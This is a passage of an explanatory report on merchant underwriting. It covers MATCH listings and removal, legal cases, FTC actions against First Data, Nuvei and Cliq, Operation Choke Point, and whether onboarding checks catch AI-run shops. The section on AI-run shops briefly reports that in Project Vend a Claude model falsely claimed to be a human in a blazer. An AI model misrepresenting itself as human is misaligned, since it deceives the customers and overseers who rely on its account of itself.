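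Mastercard forbids acquirers from listing a merchant on MATCH, or threatening to, as a way of collecting debts over minor matters. For example, a merchant's refusal to pay a disputed $500 fee is not by itself grounds for a listing. However, reason code 09 weakens this ban because it covers a merchant that is merely "likely to become unable" to pay, and an unpaid bill can be evidence of that.

### A listed owner applies with a new company

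A MATCH record can list up to five principal owners. Mastercard defines a principal owner as anyone who owns, controls or has rights to the merchant or its account, with no minimum shareholding.

Suppose an acquirer lists Ana Lee and her company, Lantern Workshops, under code 04. Two years later she applies to another processor with a new company, Harbor Classes, and now spells her surname Leigh.

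| Field | MATCH record | New application | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | Lantern Workshops | Harbor Classes | No match |
| Company tax number, address and website | Old | New | No match |
| Owner's full name | Ana Lee | Ana Leigh | Sound-alike match |
| Owner's date of birth with full name | Same date, Lee | Same date, Leigh | No match, because this test needs the exact name |
| Owner's Social Security number | Same | Same | Exact match |
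| Owner's phone number | Same | Same | Exact match |
| Owner's home address and email | Old | New | No match |

Any one of the three matches would be enough to return a possible match. Sound-alike matching covers company names, websites and addresses as well as owners' names, and catches some typing errors, such as "Rokers" for "Rogers". It will also return records of some unrelated people with similar names, so Mastercard requires the processor to confirm that the record concerns the applicant. In this case, the processor can easily do so using the Social Security number.

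The processor can then ask why Ana is on the list, since the acquirer that listed her must give another acquirer the reason code. If one cancelled workshop caused all the chargebacks, the processor might accept her and pay her only after each course takes place. Mastercard expressly allows acquirers to accept listed merchants. However, many acquirers refuse them whatever the reason for the listing, and listed merchants that do get accounts pay much higher rates, according to The Green Sheet. Stripe also generally refuses them, but may make an exception for a proven victim of identity theft.

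The FTC's *Nuvei Complaint* alleges that Nuvei, one of Reimage's payment processors, also opened accounts for merchants that other processors or banks had terminated for cause.

A processor may also search MATCH before the merchant has been listed. If the new processor searches on 1 March and the old acquirer lists Ana on 20 March, the search finds nothing. MATCH keeps each search for 365 days and produces a retroactive alert if a matching record appears in that time. The alert stays on screen for 30 days, so the processor has to check for it regularly. A processor that accepted Ana two years before the listing would get no alert unless it had searched again in the 365 days before the listing.

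### Getting off the list

MATCH deletes records automatically after five years. Before then, Mastercard may remove a merchant only if the listing was a mistake, or if the merchant was listed under code 12 and now meets the data security standards. In the second case, the merchant can apply directly to Mastercard if the acquirer won't. Even if Ana repaid every customer and never had another chargeback, she would stay on the list for the full five years.

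To get a listing removed, the merchant normally has to persuade the acquirer that added it. That acquirer must answer questions about the listing within seven days and removal requests within 30. Before these deadlines, acquirers had no duty to reply, and The Green Sheet says many payment facilitators routinely ignored such requests. Mastercard specifies that a merchant doesn't need a lawyer to ask.

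Some listings are wrong. The Green Sheet, drawing on interviews with lawyers who handle these disputes, describes four cases in which acquirers withdrew listings. In the first, a processor had frozen two accounts by mistake and reopened them but left both listings in place. In the second, the merchant's chargebacks were below the limit for code 04. The third merchant was listed because of the name on its customers' card statements, although the sales organisation that served it had approved that name. In the fourth, an acquirer reported fraud when it had closed the account because of public controversy.

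### What courts and ombudsmen have decided

Table Steaks, a restaurant and pool hall in Colorado, was hosting a regional tournament in June 1994 when its card terminal began declining every customer's card. After the restaurant had spent four days making phone calls, First Premier Bank said it had closed the account and put the restaurant on the Combined Terminated Merchant File, the predecessor of MATCH. The cause was 12 charges on two cards that one customer said might have been stolen. MasterCard's system had approved all 12 charges, and nobody had warned the restaurant.

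In *Table Steaks v. First Premier Bank, N.A.* (Anderson, 2002), MasterCard made First Premier choose between accepting liability for any future fraud at a restaurant and closing the restaurant's account, which meant listing it. First Premier closed the account, and the restaurant couldn't take cards again until November 1997, when a joint guarantor helped it find a bank. First Premier asked MasterCard to remove the listing, but MasterCard refused, and the restaurant stayed on the file until July 2000. The South Dakota Supreme Court upheld a jury award of $259,000, of which MasterCard owed $100,000, because the jury could reasonably find that both companies had unjustifiably interfered with the restaurant's business.

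More recent American cases are less conclusive, because the courts let merchants' claims proceed without deciding that the listings were wrongful. In *Rockaway Beverage, Inc. v. Wells Fargo & Co* (2019), a merchant was listed on MATCH after a customer's fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York allowed claims of negligence and gross negligence, according to Dilendorf Law Firm's *MATCH List Removal & ISO Defense*, a page advertising for clients with such disputes. The firm says a court also allowed several claims by Peter Marco, LLC, a California company whose bank had approved the structure of a high-value sale but later closed the account and listed the company. Lawyer Monthly's *Global Legal Law Firm Represents California Merchant in Suit* (2022) identifies the defendants as Bank of America and two payment companies. The Ohio court's view of negligence suggests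 that a negligence claim might fail in another state.

The facts behind a MATCH listing can be hard to judge. In March 2026, BarterPay sued Deutsche Bank and Pathward, accusing them of causing its listing with false reports and denying that it laundered transactions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *BarterPay sues Deutsche Bank and Pathward over MATCH list placement* (2026). BarterPay sells digital keys by card, and buyers exchange them for goods from other merchants. It calls this lawful barter, but a bank could reasonably worry when one company takes the card payment and another supplies the goods, even if the arrangement turns out to be permitted.

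British merchants have a cheaper option, which is to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. In *DRN-6127573*, Barclays had closed a company's account in December 2021 and listed the company on MATCH, but the company didn't find out about the listing until February 2024. The ombudsman held that Barclays could reasonably close the account but that listing a merchant requires stronger grounds, and ordered Barclays to remove the entry. The company got no compensation because it hadn't proved its losses. The decision came in early 2026, so the entry would have expired within about a year anyway.

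Square fared better in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6147081*, which concerned a sole trader it had listed under code 10 in 2023. He learned of the listing about 18 months later by requesting his personal data. The ombudsman read Square's evidence in confidence, found that the trader had probably broken Square's terms, and held that Square didn't have to explain its decision to him.

A limited company has weaker rights to see its data than an individual, as the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5631811* points out. In that case, a company made one test payment and then refused to answer Worldpay's questions about it. Worldpay put the company on Visa's list but removed it after a complaint, and the ombudsman awarded £500.

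### Is the system fair to merchants?

Merchants object that the acquirer both makes the accusation and decides whether it is true, needs only a reason to believe that a MATCH code applies, and doesn't have to hear from the merchant first. A listing lasts as long for a merchant that cancelled one workshop as for one that committed a large fraud. Mastercard is a private company, so American constitutional guarantees of due process don't bind it. Merchants have to rely on contracts, ordinary civil claims and, in some countries, an ombudsman.

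The networks have a reasonable case for moving quickly, because a fraudster who loses one account may apply for another the same day, and the next acquirer would bear the losses. MATCH is formally a source of information that each acquirer must assess for itself. Acquirers are also responsible for the accuracy of their entries and may face penalties for leaving errors uncorrected.

The need to act quickly justifies listing a merchant before a hearing, but not keeping the listing secret afterwards. By then the processor has stopped payments and secured whatever money it still holds, so telling the merchant would give a fraudster little new opportunity. An honest merchant needs to know about the listing to dispute it. Mastercard already requires the acquirer to give a merchant the reason code. Requiring the acquirer to do so automatically on the day of the listing would add little work and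 might have spared the two British merchants long delays.

Acquirers are formally free to accept listed merchants, but that is also a weak defence when so many refuse them automatically. They could use the reason codes to tell a failed business from a fraudulent one, but they have little incentive to spend an hour investigating a small merchant that will earn them a few dollars a month. Letting entries for modest chargeback problems expire after a year or two would help those merchants without making the list less effective against fraudsters.

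### When the name on the list is false

MATCH works best against an owner who applied under her own name, because she can't easily change her date of birth or Social Security number. It is much weaker when the application contained false information, because Mastercard requires the data in a MATCH record to be equivalent to what the merchant put on its application.

If the owner was a synthetic identity, the listing names a person who doesn't exist, and that name is useless to a reviewer once the people responsible stop using it. The listing can still expose them if they reuse a phone number, email address, street address or website.

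When an account was opened with a stolen identity, the record contains the details of a real person, who may not know about it. If one of the Sacramento pupils had opened a shop within five years of a listing, a search would have matched her name and Social Security number. A new acquirer that sees code 14 should check carefully that it is dealing with the genuine person. But if the acquirer that lists the account hasn't discovered the theft, it may instead use the code for excessive fraud, which makes the victim look responsible.

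A nominee's listing is accurate in that she signed the application. It may make her less willing to sign again, and it should keep a careful processor from accepting another company with her as its head. But the person who hired her can find another signer, as CardReady did more than 270 times. Mastercard's definition of a principal owner is broad enough to include a hidden controller, so an acquirer that identifies one has good grounds to add him to the record. The rule that ties the record to the application complicates this. An acquirer that closes the account without investigating who ran it will have only the nominee's name to enter.

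## What processors answer for, and Operation Choke Point

A US processor must cover a failed merchant's chargebacks whether or not it knew of any fraud. To hold the processor liable under fraud and consumer-protection laws, the government usually has to prove that it knew what the merchant was doing or avoided finding out.

### What the government has to prove

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026) lists conduct by processors that the FTC has treated as unfair: continuing to serve a merchant after learning of its fraud, helping it evade the card networks' monitoring, and ignoring the processor's own rules against such merchants.

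The statement accompanied a case against the processor Nuvei in September 2026. In it, the FTC took the position for the first time that it must prove a processor knew, should have known or consciously avoided knowing about the merchant's wrongdoing. Ferguson and Meador reason that some bad merchants will get past even a careful processor, and that a processor liable for all of them would accept only long-established businesses.

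This protects processors less than it might seem. The FTC will treat a processor as knowing whatever it would have found through the checks card networks require. A processor that never opened a merchant's website can't plead ignorance of what was on it. Mastercard's private rules therefore help determine what counts as negligence under federal law. But courts haven't necessarily accepted the FTC's reading, and a later commission could change it.

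The Telemarketing Sales Rule, which also contains the factoring ban, has a stricter knowledge test. It forbids giving substantial help to a telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the rule, so carelessness isn't enough. A processor whose overworked reviewer misses a page of complaints may have breached only the FTC Act, but if a manager told the reviewer to stop looking, the processor may also have breached the rule.

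The telemarketing rule matters because it makes it easier for the FTC to recover money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had usually used to get refunds in court didn't authorise them. The FTC can still seek them under another provision when a company breaks a rule such as this one.

| Law | What the processor must have known or intended | Possible consequences |
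|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, unfair practices | It knew, should have known or avoided knowing, on the FTC's 2026 reading | Court orders governing its future conduct |
| Telemarketing Sales Rule | It knew or consciously avoided knowing | Refunds, civil penalties and court orders |
| Federal bank-fraud statute | It knowingly took part in a scheme to defraud a bank or obtain its property by falsehood | Prison, fines and forfeiture |
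| FIRREA, a 1989 banking law | It committed one of the listed offences, such as wire fraud affecting a federally insured bank | Civil penalties, on a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case |

The bank-fraud statute applies mainly to people who deceive an acquirer, such as a sales agent who sends it applications for fictitious merchants. An underwriter who believes those applications hasn't committed bank fraud.

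### First Data

First Data, which Fiserv bought in 2019, processed payments for CardReady's sham companies. First Pay Solutions, a sales organisation owned by Vincent Ko, was the intermediary between them and was responsible for underwriting the merchants. Wells Fargo was the acquiring bank. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) alleges that First Pay opened hundreds of accounts for four schemes between 2012 and 2014. One of the schemes charged at least $28 million to stolen cards.

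Many of the applications would have failed a quick reading:

- At least 20 were almost blank and gave the same mail drop in Grandville, Michigan, as the business address.
- Forty pairs were identical, and First Pay approved both applications in each pair.
- One company claimed an office of two to four floors, but its address was a single-floor apartment.
- One coaching business had lost an account for excessive chargebacks two weeks earlier, under another name.

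In early 2012, First Pay's underwriters told Ko that some sales agents seemed to be sending false applications, and he told them to approve everything from CardReady. When other employees refused to sign off on CardReady's applications later that year, he had CardReady bypass the underwriters.

First Data could see the applications and the payments, and by April 2012 it was questioning whether to keep First Pay. At one point First Pay's merchants had more than 300,000 chargebacks in less than a year. They accounted for about 40% of the excessive-chargeback violations in First Data's business with sales organisations like First Pay. According to the FTC, a Wells Fargo executive warned in 2014 that these organisations would get Wells Fargo and First Data "in trouble with the FTC". Wells Fargo ended First Pay's contract at the end of that year.

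Visa then required First Data to pay $18.7 million, and an audit found that First Data had "no controls" over how it took on high-risk merchants in this business. The company nevertheless bought First Pay's merchant accounts in 2015 and hired Ko as a vice-president in 2017.

In 2020 First Data agreed to pay $40 million, without admitting or denying the allegations, and Ko agreed to pay about $270,000. Fiserv said the settlement concerned a single sales organisation, according to BloombergQuint's *First Data Will Pay $40 Million in FTC Deal Over Consumer Scams*. This is a limited defence because the FTC accused First Data of failing to supervise that organisation.

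The four schemes charged roughly $70 million in total. At the rate of $1.06 per $100 used in earlier sections, the payment companies would together have earned about $740,000 from those charges. High-risk merchants usually pay more, but First Data's settlement was still many times what it could plausibly have earned.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2020) requires First Data to screen certain merchants that come through these sales organisations, including sellers of debt relief and home-based internet businesses. First Data must also monitor the organisations themselves, and investigate if one organisation's merchants together have a chargeback rate above 0.75% and more than 750 chargebacks in a month. An independent assessor was to check this oversight for three years.

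### Nuvei

Nuvei allegedly processed more than $30 million between 2017 and 2023 for Reimage, the technical-support seller that Paddle also served. Nuvei's written policy barred merchants whose real owners were hidden. But Reimage's application named a paid director from Cyprus as its beneficial owner and signatory, and gave the Isle of Man address of a company-formation firm. According to the FTC, Nuvei knew that Reimage's managers worked in Israel, one floor away from some of its own staff. Nuvei's chief operating officer wanted the account open before the identity checks, writing that "KYC can follow later on". (KYC stands for "know your customer".)

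Reimage's chargeback rate was above 1% in 57 of the 60 months from January 2018. Nuvei helped it spread its sales over several accounts, so in many months no single account had enough chargebacks to trigger the networks' programs. Other warnings got through:

| Date | Warning | What Nuvei did, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Mastercard flagged 82 of 382 accounts, including Reimage's as a suspected scam | Asked Reimage to explain and kept the account |
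| March 2020 | Visa sent a report by Microsoft, whose investigator had let Reimage "find" serious threats on a clean computer | Overruled staff who wanted to close the account, and began processing subscription renewals too |
| May 2020 | Visa rejected Reimage's explanation and imposed a €25,000 fine | Took the fine out of Reimage's sales and continued |
| March 2021 | German police asked about a customer's payment | Made no further investigation |
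| September 2022 | Risk staff discussed monthly chargeback rates above 9% | Discussed management's wish for more of Reimage's business |

Nuvei's underwriters did much of what underwriters should do. They searched complaint sites, asked for proof of the Isle of Man office and recommended closing the account. Better checks would have made little difference, because the underwriters' managers already had these findings and wanted the revenue.

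Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million, about 16% of what it had processed for Reimage. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement reported by Payments Dive, Nuvei said it had cooperated fully and was committed to "robust compliance oversight".

The proposed order would bar Nuvei from serving merchants that it has reason to know are on MATCH for fraud, laundering, excessive chargebacks or certain similar reasons. A merchant listed only for insolvency could still apply. As under the Nexway and Paddle orders, Nuvei would have to investigate clients with persistently high chargeback rates and close their accounts unless strong evidence cleared them. It also couldn't use early refunds to lower a high chargeback rate without finding out why customers were complaining.

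### When a processor ignores its order

Screening orders are only useful if somebody enforces them. Cliq, the processor held in contempt in May 2026, had been under one since 2015. Orrick's *FTC reopens case against payment processor for violating 2015 order* (2026) reports that the original case involved more than $26 million in consumer harm. Cliq then processed more than $592 million for one merchant after that merchant appeared on MATCH, and about $53 million for a group involved in a criminal fraud (Orrick, 2026). The FTC says Cliq also processed sham "friendly" payments that made merchants' chargeback rates look lower.

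The FTC asked for about $52.9 million, but the court ordered $6.5 million, in part because Cliq was a payment processor. At $1.06 per $100 of sales, payment companies would together earn about $6.8 million on $645 million. A $6.5 million sanction, more than a decade after the original order, may not deter a processor that expects to keep most of its fees.

### Operation Choke Point

In these cases, the government pursued processors over specific frauds. Operation Choke Point became controversial because banks and their customers believed it also targeted lawful industries.

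The Justice Department began the operation in early 2013. Its lawyers reasoned that they could stop more fraud by acting against the banks and processors that gave fraudsters access to customers' accounts than by suing each fraudster. They concentrated on direct debits from bank accounts, which the card networks did not monitor.

Their main legal tool was FIRREA. Congress passed it after the savings-and-loan crisis, largely to protect banks from fraud, but the department used it against banks as well. The department argued that a bank that knowingly helped a dishonest merchant took part in a fraud that "affected" the bank itself by exposing it to losses and lawsuits. A federal judge in New York had accepted a similar argument in 2013, in a case against Bank of New York Mellon. The department could also demand documents under FIRREA without first suing, and it sent more than 50 subpoenas to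 banks and processors.

The first settlement came in January 2014 with Four Oaks Bank, a small bank in North Carolina. The department's complaint said the bank had let a Texas processor debit about $2.4 billion from consumers' accounts for merchants including internet payday lenders. Consumers' banks had returned more than 30% of some merchants' debits, and Four Oaks had received hundreds of notices that consumers hadn't authorised the charges. It earned about $850,000 in fees, or less than 4 cents per $100 debited. It paid $1.2 million without admitting liability. CommerceWest Bank and Plaza Bank, both in California, settled similar cases in March 2015 for $4.9 million and $1.225 million.

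### The list of risky merchants

The operation's critics pointed to a list that the FDIC had published in its journal for bank supervisors in 2011, two years before the operation began. It named about 30 types of merchant that the payments industry associated with high-risk activity. The list included Ponzi schemes and debt-consolidation scams, but also coin dealers, dating services and sellers of ammunition, tobacco and fireworks. The Justice Department sent the article containing the list to banks along with its subpoenas.

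A bank that received both could easily conclude it was safer to drop everyone on the list. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee argued in May 2014 that this was the purpose, at least for payday lenders. They published internal memos in which Justice Department lawyers recognised that banks might be dropping lawful lenders, but didn't think this should change their plans. The lawyers thought such lenders could persuade banks they were legitimate. A second staff report that December quoted FDIC officials who disliked payday lending and wanted it out of the banks they supervised.

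Defenders of the operation replied that the cases it produced rested on evidence of fraud. The case against Four Oaks concerned unauthorised debits, and no bank had to pay merely for serving an ammunition shop. Some of the lenders were making loans that were illegal where the borrowers lived. Defenders also pointed out that banks close accounts for many reasons, so a merchant that lost its account in 2014 hadn't necessarily lost it because of the operation.

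Two internal reviews partly supported the operation's defenders. In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful businesses, though some of them viewed payday lending negatively. In September 2015 the FDIC's inspector general called the agency's role in the operation "inconsequential" and found no evidence that it had used the list to target banks. But he also found that the list, which the FDIC had withdrawn in July 2014, had given some bank executives the impression that the agency disapproved of these merchants, especially payday lenders.

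Payday lenders sued the FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Reserve in 2014. A federal judge let part of the case proceed but refused an injunction in February 2017, finding the lenders unlikely to win. In August 2017 the Justice Department told Congress that the operation was over and would not be repeated. The lawsuit lasted until May 2019, when the FDIC settled without paying anything but acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies on payday lenders.

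The list was a poor guide to fraud, as the critics said, because it judged merchants by their trade. But the defenders were right about Four Oaks, where the returned debits were strong evidence whatever the merchants sold. The government could have used that evidence without circulating the list. The FTC made a similar distinction in 2018 testimony to Congress, quoted by Ferguson and Meador, saying it would still pursue processors that helped hide fraud or turned "a blind eye" to it.

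### The fair-banking order

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It criticises Operation Choke Point and opposes "politicized or unlawful debanking", which includes refusing customers because of their politics, their religion, or a lawful business that the provider disfavours for political reasons. The order gave bank regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk (the risk that bad publicity about a customer will harm the bank) from their guidance. It also directed the regulators to look for banks that had practised such debanking and to penalise them where appropriate.

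The OCC had already announced in March 2025 that its examiners would stop considering reputation risk, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. In October the OCC and FDIC proposed a rule to bar their staff from pressing banks to close accounts on these grounds. In December the OCC reported that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, including firearms, tobacco and adult entertainment.

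Supporters of these changes argue that reputation risk is so vague that an examiner can use it to punish any unpopular business. They say that if a customer threatens a bank's finances, the examiner can cite credit or legal risk and give evidence. Opponents answer that bad publicity can drive away a bank's depositors before any loss appears in its accounts, and that a private bank should be free to choose its customers.

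The order's definition of debanking covers any "financial service provider", and it told the Small Business Administration to have its lenders identify businesses they had wrongly denied payment processing. But the order directs government agencies and gives a rejected merchant no right to sue. It affects most payment facilitators through their sponsoring banks. It also doesn't change the networks' contracts, so Mastercard can still fine an acquirer over a lawful sale that it considers damaging to its brand, which was the risk at issue in the Steam dispute.

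### What this means for an underwriter

Suppose two businesses apply to the same processor. One sells ammunition online, has the necessary licences, names its real owner and has a chargeback rate of 0.3%. The other, much like Reimage, sells computer-repair software, lists a paid director as its owner and has a chargeback rate of 4%, with the chargebacks spread over several processors. An underwriter working from the 2011 list would have refused the ammunition shop and found no entry for the software seller.

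An underwriter who looks at the evidence should refuse the software seller. Under the FTC's reading, the processor would find it hard to claim it didn't know about a chargeback history it was supposed to check. The seller has no good argument under the fair-banking order, because the refusal has nothing to do with politics. The underwriter can accept the ammunition shop, perhaps with a reserve, if the acquirer and the networks allow it.

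It still makes more financial sense for a processor to refuse both. To use invented figures, if checking the ammunition shop's licences and customers takes five hours at $50 an hour, the review costs $250, which is more than the payment companies together earn in a month from a shop with sales of $20,000. A processor that refuses the shop loses a little revenue and probably faces no penalty, but if it accepts and the shop turns out to be a front, it may face chargebacks, network fines and a claim that it should have known. The order makes it harder to refuse a trade for political reasons, but a processor can still refuse a small merchant because checking it costs too much.

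The underwriter should therefore record the evidence behind each decision. For the software seller, this includes the chargeback figures and the unanswered question of who owns it. For the ammunition shop, it includes the licences, the owner's identity and any network rule that applies. If the processor later drops the shop because the processor's sponsoring bank objects, it should record that reason in the file and not claim a fraud risk that nobody found.

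## Which checks stop a business with no accountable human

Suppose an AI system runs an online shop that sells printable posters. It designs them, answers customers' emails and pays the bills. It sells 400 posters a month at $50 each, customers download them at once, and about two customers a month dispute the charge. Five companies apply to take card payments for this same shop, and they differ only in who is behind them or how they sell:

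- **Ana's shop.** Ana owns the company, says so on the form, and lets the software run it.
- **A company with no human.** It has valid registration papers, but its shares are too thinly spread for anyone to own 25%, and software makes every decision.
- **A nominee's company.** A man signs as owner and manager for a small fee and has nothing to do with the posters.
- **A company with a false identity.** The owner on the form is either a real person who has never heard of the shop or a person who doesn't exist.
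- **A reseller's supplier.** The company sells its posters through a merchant of record and has no merchant account of its own.

The shop is harmless, which makes it a hard test. Nothing about its sales gives a reviewer a reason to ask who runs it.

### Where each applicant stops

| Applicant | Where it stops | Evidence | What could expose it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's shop | Nowhere | Her identity and her link to the company are genuine | Nothing to expose |
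| Company with no human | The application form | It has nobody to enter as representative or controller | It doesn't get that far |
| Nominee's company | Usually nowhere | The nominee's documents are genuine | Devices shared with other accounts, or questions he can't answer |
| Stolen identity | The face comparison, if the processor runs one | The applicant doesn't look like the victim | A complaint from the victim |
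| Synthetic identity | The database match or document check, if the invention is poor | The details don't belong together, or the document is a forgery | Contact details or devices reused elsewhere |
| Reseller's supplier | The reseller's own identity check, if the reseller enforces it | Depends on whom the supplier names | A review by the reseller, since the acquirer may not know the supplier exists |

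Ana passes the checks because none of the rules in the earlier sections requires a human to run a shop day to day. She may not have read a customer's email in months, but the processor still knows to call her.

A company with no accountable human fails on the first page of the application because it has no representative or controller to name. Instant onboarding doesn't help, since Stripe collects the representative's details at sign-up even when it defers other checks.

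A processor can refuse this company without investigating it, but the form stops only applicants that admit they have nobody to name. A company willing to give a false name belongs to one of the next two groups.

The nominee's company will probably get its account. CardReady's sham companies lost accounts because of chargebacks and reports of prohibited sales, but two disputes a month would not start that kind of inquiry. Investigators found Brandon Becker behind CardReady's signers. If they looked behind this nominee, they might find whoever recruited him or set up the software, or they might find nobody who still controls it.

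The processor's choice of checks largely determines whether it catches the company with a false identity. If the processor asks for a document or selfie only after a database match fails, as Stripe does in Europe, someone with a complete set of stolen details might never have to provide either. The bank that holds the payout account could also catch them, though the Sacramento group got past its banks too.

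Whether the supplier can sell depends on its reseller. If the reseller allows sales before it finishes the identity check, as Paddle did with Reimage, even the company with no human might make some sales.

### Shops that AI systems have run

The documented AI-run shops all resemble Ana's. In 2025, Anthropic, an AI company, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run real businesses, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the experiment, called Project Vend, the model managed the stock and set the prices, and staff paid at an iPad beside a small refrigerator. According to Anthropic, the shop lost money, and the model sold tungsten cubes well below cost and for a while claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The claim was a malfunction rather than attempted fraud, but it gives reviewers a good reason not to accept a merchant's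 written assurance that a person is there.

Andon Labs then opened a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, in April 2026 under an AI manager called Luna, which also runs on Claude. The shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and quotes "Luna, Owner" (Andon Market), but a merchant application asks for an owner's date of birth, which Luna doesn't have. Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, and the staff are formally Andon Labs' employees, according to Fortune (2026).

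It doesn't seem to be public who holds the card-processing account at Andon Market, or who held the one for Project Vend. The founders gave Luna a corporate credit card, and Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, lists a bank account among the tools Luna can use. But being able to use an account doesn't make Luna its legal holder. Andon Labs or a related company is by far the most likely holder.

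The evidence is a little better for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where an AI manager called Mona runs on Google's Gemini. The café's website names a Swedish company, Vectorview AB, as its operator (The Northern Voices, *When Your Boss Is a Bot*). Vectorview appears to be Andon Labs under another name, because the web address of Andon Labs' profile on the site of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, uses the Vectorview name (Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*). Mona set up the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). So software handled much of the café's business with outside firms, while a registered company was named as the operator.

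Neither shop has done well. Mona started with about $21,000 and by 12 May had spent more than $16,000 of it and made $5,700 in sales. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost as much to run as the café took in, or more. Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

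A card processor has little reason to object to either shop. Customers leave with their coffee or soda, so if either shop closed, hardly anyone would have grounds to dispute a charge. The $40,000 that Luna's shop lost belonged to its backers. Luna had nothing of its own to lose, so a processor would want the backers' names.

How far these shops run without people is also debatable. Petersson describes them as having no human "decision-makers", but the SFGate reporter found that humans still approved Luna's decisions, and a clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop himself while the AI kept a checklist. The experiments test whether an AI system can manage a shop, not whether it could open a merchant account without a person, because a company with known founders was involved from the start.

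More such businesses are likely. In September Andon Labs began offering its software, Pion, to other people who want to hand a business over to AI agents. The agents have access to email, phone and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list.

### Agents that buy and agents that sell

An AI agent here is software that takes actions for somebody, such as placing an order. An agent that buys spends money from an existing account, and the payment company mainly needs to know whether the account's owner authorised the purchase. An agent that sells receives other people's money, and the processor may have to repay them. Only the seller needs a merchant account, but much of what payment companies now advertise for agents is for buying.

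Stripe Projects, for example, lets an agent open an account with a supplier such as Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and buy a web domain without a human entering card details (InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026)). Stripe's terms for the service (2026) make the person who authorises the agent responsible for everything it buys, including purchases that exceed its authority or result from a "hallucination", except those caused by Stripe's own technical errors. The person must be an adult who can sign a contract, and can't use the service if Stripe has previously terminated or suspended them.

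The contract therefore puts a human behind every purchase, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked that person's identity. No Hacks, a commentator's blog, says the agent signs up using its owner's verified identity, but under Stripe's terms, Stripe and its contractors only "may verify your identity". A shop's website and domain could exist before anyone had established who was behind them. That was true long before AI agents, and it is one reason a processor shouldn't treat a working website as proof of a real business.

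Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, offers an account that an AI agent can hold. Ant checks the agent's identity, monitors its activity in real time and lets the business intervene, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). The agent therefore has a business behind it, but it is less clear how Ant verifies that business. Ant also covers all losses when somebody tricks the agent with a malicious prompt or the agent misreads an instruction. This is attractive to customers, but it means the business's owner has less to lose by supervising the agent carelessly.

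Meow, an American financial technology company, lets an AI agent apply for a business bank account, including the identity checks. Meow's own announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), says the owner must approve each movement of money by default. Customers can loosen this. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an online shop that sets higher limits and fewer approval steps. The owner must be identifiable when the account opens but may have little to do afterwards. Processors also can no longer treat a neatly completed application as evidence that a person filled it in.

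PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents need only permission to spend money their company holds, within limits, rather than accounts of their own. A processor would find this arrangement easier to understand because the account would still belong to the company.

Stripe's "selling through agents" makes a merchant's goods available to customers' shopping agents. The merchant must first activate a Stripe account with business and personal information and connect a bank account for payouts, according to Stripe's *Sell through agents with Agentic Commerce Suite*. If the merchant joins through a platform, its own connected account is the seller (Stripe's *Sell through agents as a SaaS platform*). Stripe's published list of agent tools also covers accepting payments from agents and building a shopping agent, but not a merchant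 account that an agent holds in its own right. None of these products would help the poster company with no human.

In September Ant International (2026) announced that it was working with Mastercard and Visa on a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework, so that networks can recognise one another's registered agents. The framework is for agents that make purchases. If it were extended to sellers, a processor could use it to identify the software running a shop, but would still have to find out who owned the shop.

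Courts may not let an owner blame the software. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) recounts a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved customer wrong information about a discount. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal made the airline pay. D'Souza, writing on the website of the AI company Boardy, concludes that the economy needs AI systems that can take responsibility themselves. A processor could take a deposit from such a system today, but it would have much more trouble keeping the system out after closing its account. MATCH identifies merchants most reliably by details such as a Social Security number, and a copy of the program could apply again without sharing any of them.

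### Checks on people and checks on money

The table rates the main checks against the four requirements for an accountable human. "Strong" means passing the check is good evidence that the requirement is met, and "weak" means it is some evidence.

| Check | Exists | Has authority | Responds | Bears loss | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names on the application | Weak | Weak | None | None | Once, with updates when people change |
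| Database match | Weak | None | None | None | Usually once |
| Document, face and liveness checks | Strong | None | Weak | None | Usually once |
| Company register or signed letter | Weak | Weak | None | None | Once, and at intervals in some countries |
| Phone call | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | Once, or when something looks wrong |
| MATCH search | None | None | None | Weak | At sign-up, with alerts for a year |
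| Personal guarantee | None | Weak | None | Strong, if the signer has assets | One signature, with lasting effect |
| Requests for documents | None | None | Weak | None | Continuing |
| Payout delays and reserves | None | None | None | None | Continuing |
| Dispute, fraud and scam monitoring | None | None | None | None | Continuing |
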